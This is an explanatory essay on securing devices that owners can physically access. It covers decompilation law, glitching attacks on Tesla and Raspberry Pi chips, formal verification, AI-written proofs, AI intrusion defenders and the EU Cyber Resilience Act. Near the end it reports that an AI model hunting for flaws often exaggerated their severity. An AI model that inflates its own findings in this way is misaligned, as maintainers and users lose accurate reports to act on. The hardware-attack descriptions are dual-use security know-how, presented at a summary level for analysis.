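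In the CREATE trial, a New Zealand study of 97 children and adults published in 2022, people using open-source automated dosing software kept their blood sugar in the target range for about three hours and twenty minutes more each day than those who controlled their pumps themselves. The trial used a newer pump, so its results support automated dosing but not the open radio. A pump could offer the same benefit more safely if it accepted commands only from devices its wearer had approved.

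An attacker, a patient and a regulator all need to know what a command does and whether the machine will carry it out. The radio message that lowers a dose is the same whoever sends it, and the old pumps had no way to check whether the sender had a right to control them.

### What the law allows

Lawmakers and courts have tried to draw that line, with mixed success. European Union rules let someone with a right to use a program observe and test it and, under certain conditions, decompile it. In 2021, the EU's highest court held in Top System that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, even if the correction means disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. A contract can set conditions on such decompilation.

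The Impuls case seems close to that, but Newag (2025) argues in a white paper that only an authorised holder of the software may decompile it. According to the company, the railway never bought a licence for the control system, so the railway, SPS and the analysts all failed to qualify. If the Polish courts agree, a railway that owns a train could have no right to decompile its software to find out why it won't start.

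American copyright law generally forbids breaking a digital lock on software. The government grants exemptions every three years, and the current ones, from October 2024, cover good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices and the repair of vehicles, tractors, household appliances and medical equipment. But they don't allow anyone to sell the tools for breaking the lock, so a farmer may be allowed to break the lock on his tractor but have no practical way to do it. The government rejected a proposed exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from other obstacles, such as AI companies' terms of service.

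Computer-crime law is a separate risk for researchers. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, but a later government could withdraw that policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. None of these rules allows someone who buys a vacuum to test an attack on one that belongs to someone else.

An EU directive that applies from 31 July 2026 forbids makers of certain household products, including vacuum cleaners, from using software to obstruct repair unless they have a legitimate reason, but the directive doesn't cover trains.

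### What would be lost if nobody could look inside

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, without reading any code. Road tests can find this kind of cheating because it happens during ordinary driving. They would have been far less likely to find a lock that took effect only at particular workshops. Measurements alone also couldn't show that the excess was deliberate, which mattered in court. Kirill Levchenko, a co-author of the Volkswagen study, told UC San Diego that tests on rollers are "just not enough anymore".

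Openness also has risks. Newag argues that outsiders who interfere with a train's software could endanger passengers. This is a reasonable concern about untested changes, though Newag's own concession in court means that it doesn't apply to Dragon Sector. Published research can also help attackers. Whoever hijacked the vacuums may have learned about the PIN flaw from the talk in December 2023. But the researchers had warned Ecovacs beforehand, and without their work Swenson would have had only the company's explanation, which blamed reused passwords and left out the PIN.

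A ban on examination would also deter workshops, patients and university researchers, who publish under their own names, but would hardly deter an army with a captured drone or a criminal with a second-hand vacuum. Tamper-resistant hardware would obstruct all of them, including the machine's owner.

Regulators could instead demand the source code from makers in confidence. They would still have to confirm that the software in the cars was built from that code, and for that they would need to copy the software from a car that someone had bought.

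## Which defences held when they were tested

Researchers with physical access to chips have repeatedly bypassed their built-in protections, once with about €600 worth of tools. But professional hackers who had a helicopter's source code and access to its camera software could not reach the flight controls. These results are compatible because someone who owns a machine can disturb its electronics, whereas the helicopter's attackers had to find a mistake in its software.

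### Disturbing the chip that checks the software

Secure boot starts with a short program that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the chip, along with a fingerprint of the key that checks the manufacturer's signatures. At power-on, this program checks the signature on the next program and starts it only if the signature is valid. Each program then checks the one after it in the same way. An attacker who copies everything in the device still can't sign altered software, because the signing key never leaves the manufacturer.

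But a processor has to carry out the check, and a well-timed disturbance to its power supply can make it skip an instruction or misread a value. If that happens during the check, the chip may start software it should have refused. This is called fault injection.

In 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin used voltage glitching on the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot. They obtained root access, program code, user data, and the key, unique to each unit, that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers, according to *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the Chaos Computer Club's summary of their conference talk. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* reports that they had bought a circuit board from a scrap dealer. Notebookcheck puts the cost of the tools at €600, which doesn't include the researchers' time and specialist knowledge.

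Nearly the same attack worked on Tesla's next version of the computer. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues found no new protection against it. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. Their equipment made 33 attempts a second, so a success came about every six seconds. They could fail repeatedly without consequence because they were practising on a copy.

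Some of the inner protection seems to have held. The researchers list the unit's own key and the key that encrypts the driving model's weights among the things an attacker could extract, but two keys deeper in the chip appeared safe. They recommend key slots, which let software ask the chip to encrypt or decrypt something without ever seeing the key. (An attacker who controls the software can still ask, of course.)

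The key identifies only one computer, so it wouldn't let an attacker pose as somebody else's car. But Tesla presumably gives many cars the same model, so the weights from one scrapped board could be enough to study the model in all of them.

### A prize for breaking a chip

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, invited people to attack its RP2350 chip soon after its launch in August 2024. The chip can enforce secure boot and has write-once memory for keys. The company offered $10,000 for extracting a secret stored there. Nobody had claimed the prize after a month, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In *Security through transparency*, the company then announced four winners, along with an attack by Hextree, a security firm it had hired separately.

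| Attack | Means | Effect | Remedy when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupted power to the key memory | The chip started with its debugging access open | None |
| Marius Muench | Disturbed the supply voltage | The chip ran unsigned code | A setting |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser aimed at the exposed back of the chip | The signature check examined the wrong data | None |
| IOActive | Focused ion beam, a tool from chip laboratories | Revealed stored bits in combined pairs | Store secrets in a form that this method can't separate |
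| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Opened protected memory | A setting that also stops updates over USB |

All five attacks need physical access, and Courdesses had to grind off part of the chip's casing. Muench's entry took months and involved many dead ends. Raspberry Pi still concluded that it had overestimated both its detector for voltage disturbances and the cost of a laser attack. It expected a later version of the chip to remove the two flaws that had no remedy, but that does not protect chips already in products.

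A second contest, launched in July 2025, tested a narrower defence. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it handles, and someone who measures it often enough may work out a key. Raspberry Pi's decryption code splits sensitive values into random pieces. In the simplest version, the chip stores a secret bit of 1 as either the pair 0 and 1 or the pair 1 and 0, chosen at random. Neither piece alone reveals anything about the bit, so an attacker has to combine measurements of both.

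Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reported that nobody had won after almost six months. The company dropped one protection, the random ordering of memory accesses, and Halfacree's *Raspberry Pi Relaxes the Rules for Its RP2040 Hacking Challenge* gives the new deadline as 30 April. Six months without a winner is encouraging, though the chip also looked safe a month into the first contest. The result covers only attempts to learn the key from power measurements, so it doesn't show that the signature check would survive another laser attack.

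### Protected memory on larger processors

Some server processors encrypt a program's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on this protection. Each used a small circuit fitted between the processor and its memory. The parts for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for the other two cost less than $1,000.

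WireTap and TEE.fail worked because the processors always encrypted the same value at the same address in the same way. An observer could therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them and eventually recover keys, including some that prove to outsiders that a program is running on genuine, protected hardware. Intel and AMD, whose processors were affected, don't count physical attacks of this kind among the threats the protection is meant to stop.

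In a data centre, an attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Someone who has captured or bought a machine already has physical access and can often gain control of the operating system too. Few robots contain these processors, so the attacks are only indirect evidence about robots. But they weaken the case for relying on secure hardware to protect a program that software alone can't protect.

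Secure boot can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reported that an AI code review had found one in Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware. The flaw was in the update process and could let that part of the chip run unverified firmware. Every chip using the same version would have the same flaw.

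### Separate keys for each device

As a hypothetical example, suppose extracting a key from a chip costs $500. An attacker could expose 10,000 devices for $500 if they all share a key, but if each device has its own key, the attacker would have to spend $5 million and get hold of all 10,000. Giving each device its own key is the cheapest form of software diversity, and it remains useful when the attacker has a copy.

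It depends on how the maker produces the keys. A convenient method is to calculate each one:

```
device key = F(master secret, serial number)
```

The maker can recalculate any device's key from its serial number and the master secret, so it doesn't need to store a list of keys. But the master secret must stay out of the devices, because if every device contains it, an attacker who opens one can get every key. Ecovacs effectively had no master secret, because anyone could calculate a robot's key from its serial number. It is safer for each chip to generate its own random secret, though the maker then has to record which public key belongs to which machine and replace it after a repair.

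Separate keys weren't enough for Unitree and Shark, because their servers didn't check who owned which robot.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found the same login in every Hookii lawnmower, and they use the case to argue that per-device credentials are essential. But separate logins alone wouldn't have protected the mowers, because Hookii's message server still had its default administrator password. Anyone with that password could see a list of 267 connected mowers and send commands to any of them.

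### Keeping secrets and functions on a server

A maker can avoid giving away a secret by keeping it on its own computers. The maker can then limit queries and change the software without waiting for owners to install an update. A maker that publishes a model's weights loses both advantages, so leaving dangerous material out of training matters more for published models.

Tesla's newer Autopilot computer downloads its weights in encrypted form and gets the key from Tesla's servers, so Tesla can decide which computers receive it. The car then holds the key, so it can presumably drive without a connection, but the Berlin researchers could also try to extract it from the board.

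A function that runs only on a server stops working when the connection fails. A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and some pumping stations on mobile networks are disconnected for much longer. If the pump controller had to fetch its pressure limit from a server, it could respond to a failed link by stopping the pump, but then anyone able to jam the link could cut off the water. It could instead keep using the last limit it received, but then the limit would be stored on the device again.

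A server suits jobs that can wait, such as approving a new phone or issuing a key. Safety limits have to work offline, and someone who takes the machine apart can find them. Owners also depend on the maker to keep the server running and secure.

### Attackers who had the source code

From 2012, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether software could be secure without hiding anything. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used formal methods, in which engineers state exactly what a program must do and prove mathematically that it does. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself.

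On the quadcopter, the teams rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA (2025), and divided the mission computer's code into separate partitions. A small central program called seL4 controls which memory each partition may use and which other partitions it may send messages to. The teams didn't prove every line of the software correct, but seL4's developers had proved that its code follows its specification, including the rules on separation. A mistake in the camera software could therefore let an attacker take over the camera partition, but not write to the flight controls' memory.

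Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a demonstration of the kind of attack this prevents. Hackers entered an ordinary quadcopter through an unpatched flaw in its video camera, overwrote the keys that protected its radio link and flew it to their own base.

The professional attackers in HACMS had the design documents, source code and binaries, but they failed to break into the Little Bird helicopter from outside. DARPA then gave them control of the camera partition, and they still couldn't reach or disrupt other systems. They failed again while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board.

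*Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, from the American research institute Brookings, calls this outcome unusual because experienced hackers with privileged access to software almost always find a way in. DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the seL4 kernel's developers, wrote on the seL4 mailing list that the attackers there also failed. In 2025 DARPA said that nobody had yet hacked the system.

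The failed attempts alone would be modest evidence, since a better team or another month might have succeeded. The proof strengthens that evidence because it covers every sequence of instructions the camera software could run, including ones no attacker has thought of.

HACMS is the main counterexample to the claim that whatever can be copied can be subverted. The attackers could read everything but found no exploitable flaw in the helicopter's separation. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, its security didn't depend on keeping the design secret. The result is consistent with the narrower claim that people can change their own copy. Someone who owned a Little Bird could still replace its software. They could also disturb the processor, as the Berlin researchers did, because the proof only holds if the hardware executes instructions correctly.

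The camera partition also remained open to attack. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that hackers could still have interrupted the quadcopter's camera through its unprotected Wi-Fi. On the Little Bird, the camera could calculate a position on the ground for the helicopter to circle. Unless the flight controls checked that position, an attacker who controlled the camera might mislead them with a false one without leaving the partition. The altered pressure readings in the pump example work the same way.

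### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs like these have been too expensive for most products. The proof of seL4, a small program, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

Most of these libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed them large numbers of varied inputs to see whether anything crashes. Claude turned the tests into exact statements and then proved those. In outline, each one has this form:

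```
for every input x no longer than N bytes:
    running the test program on x never causes a memory error
```

A proof covers all of these inputs, whereas a fuzz test tries only some of them. Even 16-byte inputs have 2^128 possibilities, too many to test. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026) mentions a flaw in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and over 2 GB of memory, which ordinary testing could easily miss. When Claude found a flaw, it corrected the code and proved the corrected version.

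Claude's mistakes matter less here than in most of its work, because a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs one of the best uses of language models. If a model invents a step that doesn't follow, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library, rather than everything the 123 libraries can do. They apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, in a model of Linux. Tesla's Autopilot computer uses ARM processors, so it would need new proofs even for the same library. A program that runs several threads at once could also fail in ways these proofs don't cover.

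A few weeks later, Google DeepMind proved a stronger property of a single library. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, its team showed that the messaging app Signal's compiled encryption code meets its specification on ARM. AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof connecting the processor's instructions to the specification. Both projects worked on compiled code, so the compiler can't introduce a mistake after the proof.

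### What a proof leaves out

| Proved | Still possible |
|---|---|
| seL4 keeps programs in their partitions | False data sent through a permitted channel, or a disturbed processor |
| 239 entry points cause no memory errors, on inputs up to a set size | Longer inputs, wrong results, a missing password check |
| Signal's compiled encryption code matches its specification | A mistake in the specification, or in the rest of the app |

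*Cyber Defence*, Metz's article on start-ups that verify software with AI, identifies the main difficulty as specifying how an application should behave, because people can't anticipate everything that happens once others start using it. Suppose an engineer proves that the pump controller switches its output off whenever the reading exceeds 8 bar. If an attacker replaces the sensor, or the pipe can no longer withstand 8 bar, the proof remains true but the pipe could still burst.

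Even a correct theorem can promise less than it seems to. A compression program called lean-zip comes with a proof that decompressing a file returns the original data:

```
decompress(compress(data)) = data,  for data under 1 gigabyte
```

This theorem does not cover a file that an attacker wrote by hand, because the compressor may not have produced it. The programmer behind the site kirancodes had an AI agent test lean-zip over a weekend, with 105 million runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a bug in the runtime, the supporting software the program depends on.

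Researchers have also tried to check a robot's whole design against known attacks. In Hussain, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Tree to Model Checker*, each attack becomes a rule that lists what the attacker needs and what happens next. One of their examples is a satellite that docks using a camera:

```
if   the attacker can alter the position estimate
and  the camera channel carries that estimate
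and  the channel doesn't authenticate its data
then the attacker can falsify the estimate
```

Adding authentication makes the third condition false, and the tool then reports that the attack is blocked. It never reports that the system is secure, because the engineers may have forgotten to list something the attacker can do. Only 349 of the 558 attack types in the catalogue they use have entries with enough information to write such a rule.

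A proof that a controller follows its design wouldn't have stopped the attacks on water systems, because a controller that accepts a default password and then carries out commands from the maker's engineering software is working as designed. None of these proofs cover learned models, either. To prove that a robot always recognises a person, someone would first have to define what a person looks like in every possible camera image.

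### A defender inside the robot

A maker that can't remove every flaw can try to detect and stop attacks. Alias Robotics sells a product for this, the Robot Immune System, which combines a firewall, stricter settings and logging with an AI agent that watches for intrusions and responds to them.

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, tested the product by having an AI agent attack a Unitree G1 and a Hookii mower with and without it. With the product, the attacker achieved 14% of its objectives on the G1, down from 79%, and 8% on the mower, down from 75%. The attacker never gained root access or control of safety functions on a protected robot.

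Mayoral-Vilches's company makes both the product and the attacking agent, so someone independent should repeat the test. The paper gives detection times of under 8 seconds for the G1 and under 12 seconds for the mower, but describes them as illustrative. The text describes the robots as continuing to operate, but according to the results table the mower halted safely, so an attacker who only wanted to stop it would have succeeded.

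The security of both robots was also easy to improve. On the mower, the defender closed a maintenance service that had no password, which Hookii could have done at the factory. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the AI agent and how much from the ordinary firewall and settings. This matters to buyers because the company's researchers wrote in March that the product's older, rule-based defences weren't designed for attacks by AI.

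No one has reported testing a robot's defender against an attacker that could practise on a copy of it. The published comparison used the same attacking agent in both conditions, with no reported attempt to retrain or adapt it to the defence. The hardened Go programs did well against the adversaries they were hardened against but lost to newly trained ones. A robot's defender may do better because it can close a security hole completely.

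Contests between AI agents have had more mixed results. Mayoral-Vilches cites one by the same company in which defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws while attackers gained entry in 28.3% of cases. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if it kept the service running and prevented every intrusion, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. Mayoral-Vilches also acknowledges that attackers could target the defending agent, which is itself a program with powerful access to the robot.

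### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has begun to make security a condition of sale through its Cyber Resilience Act, which has been in force since 10 December 2024 and covers products with digital elements, including consumer robots. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, giving an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

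From then on, makers will have to assess each product's risks and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They will also have to list its software components, accept vulnerability reports from researchers, and supply security updates throughout a declared support period. Hypershell, which told researchers that it wasn't accepting such reports, would have to start accepting them to keep selling its exoskeleton in the EU.

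Mayoral-Vilches objects that the certificate can become outdated while the product stays the same. The Act requires the maker to assess the product when it goes on sale and to repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification, not when attackers' capabilities change. If a better AI model appears a month after the sale and finds a flaw that was there all along, an attacker can break into a product that met the requirement on the day of sale.

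Tests of successive models support this concern. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic gave nine models the same code from old programs, which contained 21 known logic errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models may have been trained on descriptions of some of the errors, so the fairer comparison uses the nine errors that no model recognised when asked. Of those nine, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five.

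Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). By 22 May 2026, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and released 97 fixes. Outside firms confirmed 91% of the 1,900 candidates they reviewed, but these probably weren't a random selection, and the model often exaggerated how severe the flaws were. Of eight published flaws that it rated critical, independent scorers agreed on only one. A newly found flaw therefore doesn't always make a certified product dangerous.

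Mayoral-Vilches also cites data in which the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The data cover only exploited flaws, which are under 1% of the total in recent years. Mayoral-Vilches also notes that most of the fall came before AI agents could develop exploits. The trend is a reason to patch faster, whatever its cause.

The paper concludes that certification should become continuous, with an AI agent repeatedly testing each product against current attacks. Alias Robotics would benefit from such a rule, but the objection to the certificate is sound, and buyers shouldn't read a certificate as a promise that a product will still be secure next year. The objection is weaker against the Act as a whole, because the duty to fix flaws continues after the sale. A maker that learned of a serious flaw from a new AI model and ignored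 it would be breaking the law even if its certificate was still valid.

That duty ends with the support period, and it requires the maker to provide a fix but doesn't require the owner to install it. A pump controller may run for many years after its support ends. Newer models will keep finding flaws in its firmware, which the maker will no longer have to fix.
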